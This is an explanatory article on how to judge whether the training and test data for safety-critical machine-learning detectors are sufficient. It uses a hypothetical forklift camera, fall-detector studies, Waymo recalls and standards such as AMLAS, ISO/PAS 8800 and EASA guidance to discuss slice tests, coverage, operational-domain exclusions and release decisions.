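Newer detectors that learn from simulated falls do better, but the evidence is mixed. *The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate on the Performance* describes a neural network that detected 87 of 90 simulated falls, 18 of 22 real falls in one collection, and 48 of 49 real falls in another. However, the researchers used a score threshold of 0.4 for the first collection of real falls and 0.85 for the second, so the results don't show how a detector with one fixed threshold would perform on both.

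They also had one person wear a prototype for a week. It raised 58 false alarms, about eight a day, though it had raised only one during 270 ordinary activities in the laboratory. *costream* (2025) explains why laboratory tests hide this problem. Researchers commonly cut out a short window around each fall and test whether the detector classifies it correctly. This does not measure how often the device would sound an alarm during the rest of the day.

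Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, tested six methods on continuous recordings containing 465 simulated falls and 150 real ones. The most complex models did best on simulated falls but got much worse when they were applied to real falls or trained on few examples. A simpler method, which summarises how the acceleration values are distributed within each part of a window, did best on the real falls, so, as in the mine, choosing a model by its results on the easier test would have meant choosing the wrong one.

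More realistic simulations may help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* modelled its laboratory falls on the most common circumstances of real ones. Its detector found 8 of 10 real falls, a sample too small to show that the realism made a difference. According to the review *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, developers still test most wearable detectors on healthy volunteers who simulate falls.

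The forklift's makers also depend on staged scenes, because they cannot ask anyone to crouch in front of a moving forklift. Colleagues who know the forklift is coming will probably crouch in full view and hold still. A better final test is to mount the camera on forklifts at a new site and record its decisions without letting it control the brakes. People can then review the complete recordings for misses and false alarms.

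### Testing each slice

A good overall result at a new site can hide a weakness in one condition, so the makers also need a separate result for each condition relevant to safety. They should choose these conditions and the highest acceptable miss rates before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to merge a bad result with a good one, or to decide afterwards that a 3 per cent miss rate was acceptable.

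Under the hazard analysis for the invented forklift, the detector may fail in at most 1 per cent of approaches. Suppose a trial at new warehouses gives these results. The upper bound is the highest miss rate consistent with the data at 95 per cent confidence.

| Slice | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Upper bound | Compared with the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, upright | 2,400 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.4% | Meets it |
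| Night | 800 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.97% | Meets it |
| Low sun | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% | Exceeds it |
| Crouching | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Undecided |
| Crouching in low sun | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | Undecided |

The last slice has the lowest miss rate, but that rate is supported by the weakest evidence. The camera clearly fails in low sun, because a camera that missed 1 per cent of people on average would miss 12 or more out of 400 less than once in 1,000 tests.

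These bounds assume independent encounters, so each slice needs many different people. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) simulated comparisons between two equally accurate models. When they treated every window as independent, 72 per cent of the comparisons wrongly showed a difference in performance on new people, against an intended 5 per cent. Averaging each person's results first reduced this error rate to 5.5 per cent.

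Checking many slices also makes chance failures likely. Suppose the camera's true miss rate is 0.3 per cent in each of 20 separate slices, and the makers require 300 encounters without a miss in each. The camera has a 41 per cent chance of passing any one slice and practically no chance of passing all 20. If the makers instead allowed up to 12 misses in 2,000 encounters per slice, the camera would pass all 20 about 84 per cent of the time, but the test would need 40,000 encounters. This is another reason to reserve strict limits for the few most hazardous slices.

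A bad camera can also pass by chance. If the miss rate were exactly 1 per cent in all 20 slices, one slice would pass on average. If the makers plan to approve the camera for whichever conditions pass, they can allow for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 20, a method known as the Bonferroni correction. Each slice then needs about 600 encounters without a miss instead of 300. They don't need the correction if every slice has to pass, because a single bad slice would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing.

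### Artificial fog and noise

Recordings of bad weather are scarce. Foggy Driving, a test set of real foggy scenes, has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Developers therefore add artificial fog, rain, blur or noise to clear images. They can keep the original labels, vary the strength of the effect and find the point at which the detector starts to miss people.

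A common formula for fog mixes the true brightness J of each point with the brightness A of the fog, depending on the distance d:

I = J × e^(−βd) + A × (1 − e^(−βd))

With a fog density β of 0.1 per metre, a person 8 metres away keeps 45 per cent of their contrast, and a person 20 metres away keeps 14 per cent. Simpler methods add the same haze to the whole image, regardless of distance. None of these methods adds droplets on the lens or the glare of headlights in fog.

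In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of test for models that label every pixel of a street scene. The correlations below show how closely the models' scores on artificially altered images followed their scores on real ones.

| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
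| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Their conclusion that nobody needs to go out and photograph such conditions is too strong for a safety device. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation between models, and even a high correlation helps to rank models without showing how many people a particular model will miss. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a test's name is not a reliable guide to the real conditions it predicts. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness change makes images lighter.

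*CrowdCC* (2026) makes artificial rain and snow more realistic by matching selected features of real photographs, but warns that this does not show whether results carry over to real weather. For the forklift, failure in light artificial fog would be a good reason to investigate. Adding fog to the ODD would require recordings of real fog, even if the system passed the artificial test.

### If the held-out results are good, why measure coverage?

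Coverage is only an indirect sign of how a model will perform. In the driving experiment by Braat and colleagues, it accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in errors. A test at a new site measures errors directly and can also expose problems that nobody listed. *WILDS* did not need a list of every kind of vegetation to find that its model did worse at new cameras. If the makers could test a model on a large random sample of future sites and seasons, a good result would be better evidence than any coverage score.

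The same team usually chooses the training and test sites, and often records them in the same months. Suppose the forklift's makers record six warehouses during a dry August, then train on five and test on the sixth, leaving out a different one each time. The camera does well in every test. But all the floors were dry, so the tests can't show whether it would brake for reflections on a wet floor. They would also miss a problem with a rarer feature, such as a mirrored door, if none of the six warehouses had one.

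A coverage count of the test set would reveal the lack of wet floors only if the list of conditions to count includes the state of the floor. Otherwise, the makers would have to test in another season to find the problem.

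## Filling a gap or restricting where the device operates

After the trial at new warehouses, the makers of the hypothetical forklift camera have a list of weaknesses and too little money to fix them all. They can rank the weaknesses by multiplying how often each condition occurs, how often the camera misses people in it, and how badly those people could be hurt.

### Ranking the gaps

Moustafa and colleagues write the total risk of a model as a sum over all combinations of conditions o:

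R = Σ p(o) × R(o)

Here p(o) is how often the combination o occurs, and R(o) is the average loss when it does. Each gap therefore adds p(o) × R(o) to the expected loss. This accounts for severity if a crushed leg is assigned a larger loss than a bruise.

In the invented example, a truck has 5,000 encounters with people a year, 100 of them on the yard's 20 foggy days. In a small supervised test, the camera missed 20 of 40 people in fog. Suppose also that the 40 crouching people from the low-sun trial were among its 400 low-sun encounters. Crouching people get a severity of 3 because they cannot step aside, and everyone else gets 1. The figures in brackets use the upper bound on the miss rate.

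| Condition | Encounters per truck per year | Miss rate | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in the yard | 100 | 50% (64%) | 1 | 50 (64) |
| Low sun, not crouching | 450 | 3.3% (5.3%) | 1 | 15 (24) |
| Night | 1,250 | 0.4% (0.97%) | 1 | 5 (12) |
| Low sun, crouching | 50 | 0% (7.2%) | 3 | 0 (11) |

The last row stays on the list because of its upper bound, and the sensible next step for it is more testing. Multiplying also assumes that a severity of 3 means three times the harm of a severity of 1. The severity classes in a hazard analysis often only rank accidents, so makers can't simply multiply by the class number.

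Collecting more data is not always the right response to a high score. Moustafa and colleagues distinguish gaps caused by an unsuitable model, by noise or ambiguity in the recordings, and by recordings that leave something out. More recordings of the same kind mainly help with the last. If fog hides people from the camera, the makers have to address the top item on the forklift's list by using a different sensor or restricting where the forklift operates.

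### Recording the missing condition

Recording the missing condition with the production camera is the most dependable way to fill the gap, because the new data show the effects of the real lens and the real glare. This is justified when people can stage the scenes safely and the condition occurs often enough.

Suppose the model in the warehouse trial had learned from 500 low-sun encounters and missed 3 per cent of people in low sun, against a limit of 1 per cent. Even if its errors follow the plain power law, the more optimistic of the two learning curves fitted earlier, it would need about 60 times as many encounters, or 30,000, to meet the limit. Low sun at a west-facing door might last an hour and a half on a clear evening. If the makers can stage 20 encounters an hour, they could collect 30 an evening at one door, so 30,000 would take 1,000 clear evenings. Collecting another 2,000 encounters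 at five doors would take about two weeks of clear evenings and lower the expected miss rate to roughly 2 per cent.

The team should record empty doorways in low sun. If nearly every low-sun image contains a person, the model can learn to treat glare as a sign of a person, and the truck will then brake at sunset when no one is there.

### Choosing which recordings to label

A fleet's thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings may already include plenty of low sun. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which examples to have a person label next. The best-known method, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples on which the model's scores are least decisive. It will pass over examples in which the model confidently misses someone, and the examples it picks may not be suitable for training the next model.

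In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Katragadda, Cody and colleagues instead tried choosing examples that contain combinations of values missing from the labelled data. Their method checks each unlabelled example for groups of one to six values that the labelled data lack. Each missing group of t values adds 1/t to the example's score.

Suppose the forklift's labelled data contain every pair and triple of values except those that combine low sun with crouching. An unlabelled image shows a crouching person in dark clothing, in clear air and low sun. Labelling it would supply one missing pair, two missing triples and one missing group of four, so it scores 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/4 = 1.42. An image whose only novelty is its full combination of four values scores 0.25, so it has lower priority for labelling. The researchers' most successful version multiplied this score by the model's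 uncertainty.

The researchers tested it on six small public tabular datasets of 414 to 28,066 rows, none of which contained sensor data. They used a random forest to help choose the rows to label, then trained two other models on the same rows. The table gives median results on a common scale, where higher is better.

| How the rows were chosen | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
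|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
| Uncertainty | 0.498 | 0.129 | 0.003 |
| Coverage | 0.160 | 0.344 | 0.534 |
| Coverage × uncertainty | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.908 |

Coverage alone did worse than random choice on two of the three models. The combination did well, especially when another model reused the labels, but the scale exaggerates its lead. In the unscaled results, it beat random choice by at most 6.5 per cent and did worse in 4 of 18 comparisons.

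This 2023 experiment used easy material, because every row in those tables already listed its values. Forklift images do not come with labels such as "crouching". The makers can work out when the sun is low from the time and the direction the door faces, but they need a labelling tool for posture, and its errors can hide the pairs they are looking for. The 2026 study of carbon atoms described earlier also found that filling gaps barely beat random choice. A cautious team might spend half its labelling budget on missing combinations and uncertain images and the other half on a random sample. The random sample would also show how common each condition is.

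### Simulated, generated and altered images

Some scenes, such as a person crouching in front of a moving truck, are too dangerous to stage. Moustafa and colleagues list 3D engines, video games and generative AI as sources of synthetic images. A 3D engine also supplies exact labels, since the software placed the person in the scene.

The weakness of synthetic images is that they differ from real ones, a difference called the domain gap. A simple renderer calculates only the light that reaches the lens. In a real camera, the lens scatters some of that light, the sensor saturates and adds noise, and the processor changes the exposure and contrast. These later steps matter a great deal when the sun is low.

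Suppose a doorway has a brightness of 10,000 units and a person standing in it has 500. In the rendered image, the doorway is 20 times brighter than the person, who is easy to find. In the real camera, sunlight scattered inside the lens adds 10,000 units everywhere, so the values become 20,000 and 10,500 and the ratio falls below two to one. If the sensor saturates at 10,000, both come out white and the person disappears. A model trained on the rendered images has learned an easier task than finding people in images from the real camera.

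Engineers can narrow this gap by measuring the production camera's scatter, noise and saturation and adding them to the simulation. They can check the result by comparing a photograph of a staged scene with a rendering of it. Generative AI imitates photographs, so its images may look more natural, but their glare may not match what this camera would produce. Photographers also tend to delete pictures in which the subject has vanished, so a generator's training data may include few of them. The generator may also produce a sitting figure when a developer requests a crouching one, so somebody has to check the labels.

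Moustafa and colleagues warn, citing a 2018 study by Tremblay and colleagues, that models trained only on synthetic data may do poorly on real scenes. They recommend mixing synthetic images with real ones, and suggest varying the simulated scenes at random or introducing difficult examples gradually. They give this advice without an experiment to support it, so it is only a reason to try the mixture. Artificial fog also matched real fog poorly in the earlier comparison, which is a reason for caution.

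The only convincing test uses real recordings. Suppose the forklift's makers train one model on their existing data, a second with 2,000 simulated low-sun encounters added, and a third with 2,000 simulated encounters in ordinary light added. They then compare the three models on real recordings at the same false-alarm rate.

| Invented results, misses per 1,000 encounters | Simulated low sun | Real low sun |
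|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 120 | 30 |
| With simulated low sun | 15 | 27 |
| With simulated ordinary light | 110 | 28 |

A team that tested only on simulated images would report an eightfold improvement. On real images taken in low sun, the difference between 30 and 27 could easily be due to chance, and simulated images of ordinary light did about as well. The simulated low-sun images did not fill the gap, so the makers should improve the simulation or stop paying for it.

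Augmentation alters real recordings, for example by darkening an image or tilting it by two degrees. It takes little work, and the labels usually stay the same or change in a known way. It suits changes that affect the sensor simply, such as a small error in mounting angle. It is less suitable for low sun, because brightening a picture of a doorway does not reproduce how glare hides a person. Altering 500 encounters in ten ways also adds no new people or doors to the data.

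### Using a larger model to train a small one

A small model may do badly in low sun because it has learned too little about people in general. Pretraining addresses this by training the model on a large, varied dataset first, then on the forklift's own recordings. In the radar experiment by Huang and colleagues, training a model on one task before adapting it to another helped as much as having up to five times the data.

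The best pretrained models are usually too large for the truck. In distillation, developers use such a model to train a small one:

loss = (1 − λ) × error against human labels + λ × error against the large model's scores

The developers choose λ between 0 and 1. For unlabelled images they use only the second error, so they can train on evening recordings that nobody has had time to label. The small network in the driving study by Yildiz and colleagues learned from a large model's labels in a similar way.

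Distillation is justified if the large model does much better than the small one in the weak condition, which the makers can check in an afternoon by running the large model on their low-sun test recordings. If the small model misses 3 per cent of people, it can learn from a large model that misses 1 per cent, but it can't gain much from one that misses 2.8 per cent. The small model will also copy the large model's mistakes, since every person the large model overlooks becomes an example of an empty doorway.

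### Adding a sensor or changing the site

None of these methods recovers a person from a blank white image. Another sensor might detect the person, as long as it fails in different circumstances from the camera. Radar does not depend on daylight, but the single-chip radar that Huang and colleagues tested often missed people who stood or sat still, so both sensors could miss a person crouching in a doorway.

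Changing the site may be cheaper. A hood over the lens or a blind on the west door reduces glare before it reaches the sensor and costs far less than putting a radar on every truck.

### Excluding a condition

The makers can also leave the gap unfilled and remove the condition from the operational design domain (ODD). On paper this takes one line. In the warehouse, the truck has to recognise the excluded condition and then do something safe. If E is the number of encounters in that condition, r the share in which the truck recognises it, m the usual miss rate and f the rate at which the safe response fails, the expected number of people left unprotected is:

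E × ((1 − r) × m + r × f)

For low sun, suppose E is 500 a year, r is 95 per cent, m is 3 per cent and f is 0.1 per cent. The truck would then miss about 1.2 people a year instead of 15. But this assumes that the truck's failures to recognise low sun are unrelated to the camera's failures to find people. If the truck judged glare from the same images, the 25 encounters a year in which it failed to recognise low sun could include all 15 of the original misses. A rule based on the clock and the site plan avoids that connection.

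In six events in April 2026, Waymo's driverless cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains the company's own account. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures against this. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

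The problem came back. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its operating domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closures. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a remedy.

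The narrower domain may still have helped despite the three entries, since nobody has published how many it prevented. But a rule against closed lanes is harder to apply than a rule against freeways, which needs only a map. The car must either recognise a closed lane, which was one of the original weaknesses, or have an up-to-date list of closures. Makers should define exclusions by a simple, independent signal, even if that rules out some conditions the device could have handled.

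The safe response needs the same scrutiny. Slowing the forklift shortens its braking distance and gives the camera more time, but may not reduce the risk enough. In the earlier example, the detector found a person facing the truck against the sun in half the images, and the truck braked after three detections in a row. If the person is 5 metres ahead and the truck is moving at 3 metres per second, the camera takes nine images before the truck must brake, and the chance of not detecting the person three times in a row is 54 per cent. At 1 metre per second the camera takes 47 images, and the chance falls to about 2 per cent, which is still above the 1 per cent limit. These figures also assume that the images are independent, so they don't cover glare that hides the person for five seconds, in which case slowing to 1 metre per second will not help.

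### The choice for low sun

Suppose the makers review the 12 people missed in the 400 low-sun encounters and find that in 3 cases the image was blank where the person stood. Better training can't remove those 3 misses. A miss rate of 1 per cent would allow 4 misses in total, so training would have to eliminate at least 8 of the other 9.

| Invented option | Expected result in low sun | Main objection |
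|---|---|---|
| Record 2,000 more encounters | About 2% missed | Still above the limit |
| Add simulated images | 2.7% missed, no clear improvement | The glare is unrealistic |
| Distil a larger model | At best close to the larger model's miss rate | Blank images remain |
| Add a radar | 0.3% missed, if it finds nine in ten of the people the camera misses | It may miss people who keep still |
| Keep trucks away from west doors in low sun | Almost no encounters | Longer routes |

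The exclusion is the only option that works immediately, so the makers should start with it. From two hours before sunset, trucks use the north door. If a driver approaches a west door anyway, the truck stops 5 metres short of it, at a marked line, and a supervisor must check the doorway before the truck goes on. East-facing doors need the same rule after sunrise. The rule will also apply on cloudy evenings when the camera would have worked well, which takes some extra time but avoids having to judge the glare.

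The makers can use those evenings to record 2,000 staged encounters with parked trucks, fit hoods to a few cameras and test a radar on people who crouch without moving. If a customer has only west-facing doors, the exclusion is too restrictive to keep, and a second sensor is easier to justify. The camera misses half the people in fog, so the makers should exclude the yard on foggy days rather than wait for more images.

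### Waymo's school-bus repair

A repair can pass its tests without fixing the whole problem. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature made the cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo identified the behaviour in October and wrote a fix. After what the company calls successful validation, it installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and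 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

Waymo could also have restricted when its cars drove. The Austin school district had counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo would have needed only a clock and a map to enforce those hours. On 24 November, Topka asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human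 drivers in this respect.

At 7.55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, during hours the school district had asked Waymo to avoid, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. Its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account but does not yet give a probable cause. If the account is right, a human error allowed the car to continue after it had stopped, so a test of the software alone could have missed this failure.

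On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding and that the total number of incidents is not public.

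The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and the later period may have been much longer. If there were 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the following 45, the weekly rate would have fallen by 70 per cent. The published figures aren't enough to calculate the real change. Still, Waymo had called the fix sufficient, and the incidents continued. Its figure for citations since March is encouraging but limited, because a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it, and the period includes the school summer holidays.

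No source establishes that training data were the cause. Waymo blames a conflict between two parts of its software. The recall report does not say whether the new prediction method learned from data, and its field for describing the cause is blank. More pictures of school buses might not have helped a car that had already recognised the bus and stopped.

The forklift's makers should keep the low-sun restriction while they check the repair. As in a trial at a new site, a driver or supervisor controls the truck near the west door while the repaired camera only records its decisions. At the usual rate of 500 low-sun encounters a year per truck, one truck would need about seven months to collect 300, and ten trucks about three weeks. The makers should also run the old model on the same recordings. If it misses as few people as the new one, the improvement came from easier conditions, not the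 repair.

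## Deciding whether the data are sufficient for release

The makers of the hypothetical forklift camera now have coverage counts, test results from new warehouses and restrictions for fog and low sun, but they still have to decide whether these are enough to let the truck brake by itself. A safety argument is a written case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides one claim about the device into narrower claims and gives the evidence for each, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

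### A one-page argument for the forklift

In an invented example, removing fog and low sun from the operational design domain (ODD) reduces the number of valid pairs of conditions from 130 to 105.

| Part of the argument | Invented forklift camera |
|---|---|
| Claim | In at least 99% of approaches, the camera confirms a person while the truck is still 3 metres away, whether the person is upright, crouching or partly hidden |
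| ODD | Warehouse and yard, up to 3 metres per second; day, dusk and night; clear air, rain and dust; dry and wet floors |
| Data requirements | Production cameras; at least ten training encounters for each valid pair; no person, site or camera in both the training and test sets |
| Coverage results | All 105 pairs have at least ten encounters |
| Slice tests at new sites (upper bounds on the miss rate) | Upright by day 0.4%; night 0.97%; partly hidden, rain, dust and wet floors each below 1%; crouching 1.8% |
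| Known gaps and their treatment | Fog: trucks stay out of the yard. Low sun: trucks avoid the doors that face it, or stop while a supervisor checks the doorway. Combinations not yet seen: about 2% of encounters |
| Plan for use | The model stays frozen, the makers review a random sample of recordings, and a named manager can switch the function off |

The evidence does not support the claim that the camera misses no more than 1 per cent of crouching people. The trial included 300 encounters with them and one miss, but 40 of those encounters took place in low sun, which is now outside the ODD. The remaining 260 are consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.8 per cent. The camera may well meet the limit, since it missed only 0.4 per cent of the people in those 260 encounters.

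They could hide the problem by merging the results for crouching and upright people, which would give 2,660 encounters, six misses and an upper bound of 0.4 per cent. They could also hide it by declaring crouching people outside the ODD, but the truck cannot control anyone's posture, and workers will still bend down to pick up boxes they drop.

The makers therefore decide to hold the release and run another trial in which the camera only records its decisions. They set the rule in advance that the camera passes if it has at most five misses in 1,050 new encounters with crouching people. A camera that misses 1 per cent would pass about one time in twenty, and one that misses 0.3 per cent would pass nine times in ten. If 8 per cent of encounters involve a crouching person, 20 trucks with 20 encounters a day each would need about 33 working days. The earlier 260 encounters don't count, because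 the makers have already seen those results.

A site manager might reasonably object that the delay leaves people without an automatic brake. The makers could respond by releasing the camera as a backup, with the driver still responsible and the site's speed limits and separate walkways unchanged. They would then need to support a different claim, that adding the camera does not make the site more dangerous. To do so, they would have to show that needless braking doesn't throw loads off the forks and that drivers don't start to brake later because they trust the camera.

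### From a safety target to a miss rate

The limit of 1 per cent needs a justification too. Suppose the site accepts at most one serious collision per 1,000 truck-years, and each truck has 5,000 encounters a year. If a driver without the camera would hit somebody once in 50,000 encounters, each truck would have 0.1 collisions a year. A camera that misses 1 per cent of those people reduces this to 0.001 a year, or one per 1,000 truck-years, which meets the target. But if drivers would hit somebody once in 5,000 encounters, the limit has to be 0.1 per cent and the test needs ten times as many encounters.

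No amount of camera data will show how often drivers fail. The calculation also assumes that the driver and the camera fail independently, but the same glare can blind both.

Ganesh Pai gives a more detailed derivation in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. His example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a failure counts as minor, and the target for the whole system is at most one failure per 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this allowance between the parts of the system, and the sign detector's share is 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

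The detector examines 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. The system therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that limit, the chance of failure is about 0.00005. So a detector that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may fail only twice in 10,000 operations.

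He then calculates how many samples would show that the measured miss rate is close to the true one. For a tolerance ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, the number is:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.012 (half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1) and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 independent samples. Pai points out that the formula assumes the worst case, so other methods could justify using fewer samples.

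The derivation assumes that misses are independent, which is also the weakness of the nine-image calculation for the robot arm. Suppose the detector misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, perhaps because of dirt on the sign, and finds the others every time. It still misses signs in 10 per cent of images, but the system fails in 10 per cent of operations, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting requirements as long as engineers verify them on real sequences. His claim that the requirements meet the target "by construction" is too strong, because it holds only if the misses are independent.

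Engineers can avoid the assumption by testing the final confirmation directly, but by the rule of 3 / p they would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations without a failure. The forklift's requirement applies to whole approaches for the same reason.

The permitted miss rate also depends on the method used to derive it. An earlier analysis of the same aircraft system used a cruder approximation and allowed the detector to miss 19 per cent of images. Pai notes that current aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a model's miss rate from a safety target. Until it does, reviewers should expect to see the derivation and to question each assumption in it.

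### What an independent reviewer should ask to see

The reviewer should be someone who neither built the model nor depends on its sale. University of York guidance recommends a separate verification dataset that an independent team can use.

| Ask to see | Stop the release if |
|---|---|
| The derivation of the permitted miss rate | Nobody can explain where the number came from |
| The ODD and everything excluded from it | An excluded condition can occur and the device has no safe response |
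| The number of people, places and days behind each hazardous slice | The makers know only the number of images |
| A record of which people, sites and devices are in each dataset | The test set shares them with the training set, or the record is missing |
| The test plan, with its date | The makers chose the limits after seeing the results |
| Every test of every version, including failures | The makers retrained after a failure and reused the same test |
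| Results from the compressed model on the production device | The results come from the workstation version |
| The name of the person who can stop use | Nobody has that authority |

NHTSA made this kind of request when it asked Tesla for its counts of fog, glare and dust examples. The reviewer should also watch 20 randomly chosen encounters from each rare slice. This takes an afternoon and can reveal problems that the counts don't show, such as the same worker appearing in all 20.

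The reviewer should also check whether the condition each restriction is meant to prevent can still occur. Under the forklift's low-sun rule, trucks use the north door before sunset, but a truck can then turn west in the yard and face the sun. The makers would have to keep trucks out of the yard at those hours or show that buildings shade the whole route.

A supplier cannot satisfy any of these requests just by replying that the model has never failed in testing. A missing answer should stop the release only if the claim depends on it. For example, it matters little that a supplier cannot say how many images show snow if the truck never leaves a heated warehouse.

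### What York, ISO and EASA require

AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a voluntary method for building a safety argument alongside the model. Its six stages run from the system's safety requirements to deployment. At the data stage, developers write and justify requirements for the data, then produce evidence that the datasets meet them.

The University of York's guidance on training data lists four properties that developers should demonstrate. Relevant data match the intended setting, so a dataset of German road signs is unsuitable for a vehicle in Britain. Complete data include suitable distributions and combinations of features. Balance concerns proportions, such as the number of examples in each class, and accuracy covers sensor and labelling errors. This definition of completeness is broader than EASA's because it includes distributions as well as combinations,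 so suppliers who claim completeness should say which definition they are using.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and it is not law. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the specification's dataset lifecycle: requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks whether the data meet the written requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements suit the intended use. The specification also recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation.

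ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties of a safe dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Putting successive video frames into both the training and test sets would violate independence, as would recording all the data on the same streets in the same weather.

Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip company Qualcomm, illustrate the process with a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. They write three requirements:

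- The real-world test set contains at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully labelled.
- No labelled pedestrian is more than 70 per cent hidden.

The engineers then define cases that the checking process should pass or fail. A dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails, because 1,500 images missed the labelling stage. A pedestrian passes at 70.0 per cent hidden but fails at 70.1 per cent. They also use their experience to suggest hazards that the requirements omit, in this case shadows that the model mistakes for obstacles, and propose adding simulated shadow scenes to the test set.

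These checks can catch mistakes, but they don't show that the data are sufficient. A camera taking ten images a second records 2,200 frames in less than four minutes. Ten thousand labelled images of an empty road at noon would pass the second requirement, and a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would pass the third. The 70 per cent limit also excludes mostly hidden pedestrians, whom a car will still meet. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to ensure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but they give no calculation, and their case study includes no results from a trained model. They also treat the simulated shadow scenes as objective evidence of safety, although an improvement on simulated images may not carry over to real ones. Their example is a useful template for tracing each data requirement to a safety requirement, but other teams should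 not copy its numbers.

EASA's guidance for aviation, from March 2024, is more specific about coverage. Stefani and colleagues identify the objectives and the expected means of meeting them:

| EASA reference | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-04 | Set quality requirements for the training, validation and test data, including completeness, representativeness and traceable origin |
| DM-07-2 | Show that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs |
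| DM-07-5 | Address independence in how the datasets were sampled |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the test set covers the whole ODD |
| LM-16 | Address coverage of pairs of ODD conditions |

The guidance is not law, but an applicant who ignores it would have to persuade the agency in another way. EASA has since proposed more detailed specifications.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements depend on the system's intended purpose, and the data must reflect the setting where the system will operate. Providers must also assess how much data they need, identify gaps and decide how to address them. The Act is binding, unlike the guidance described above, but these duties do not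 apply yet.

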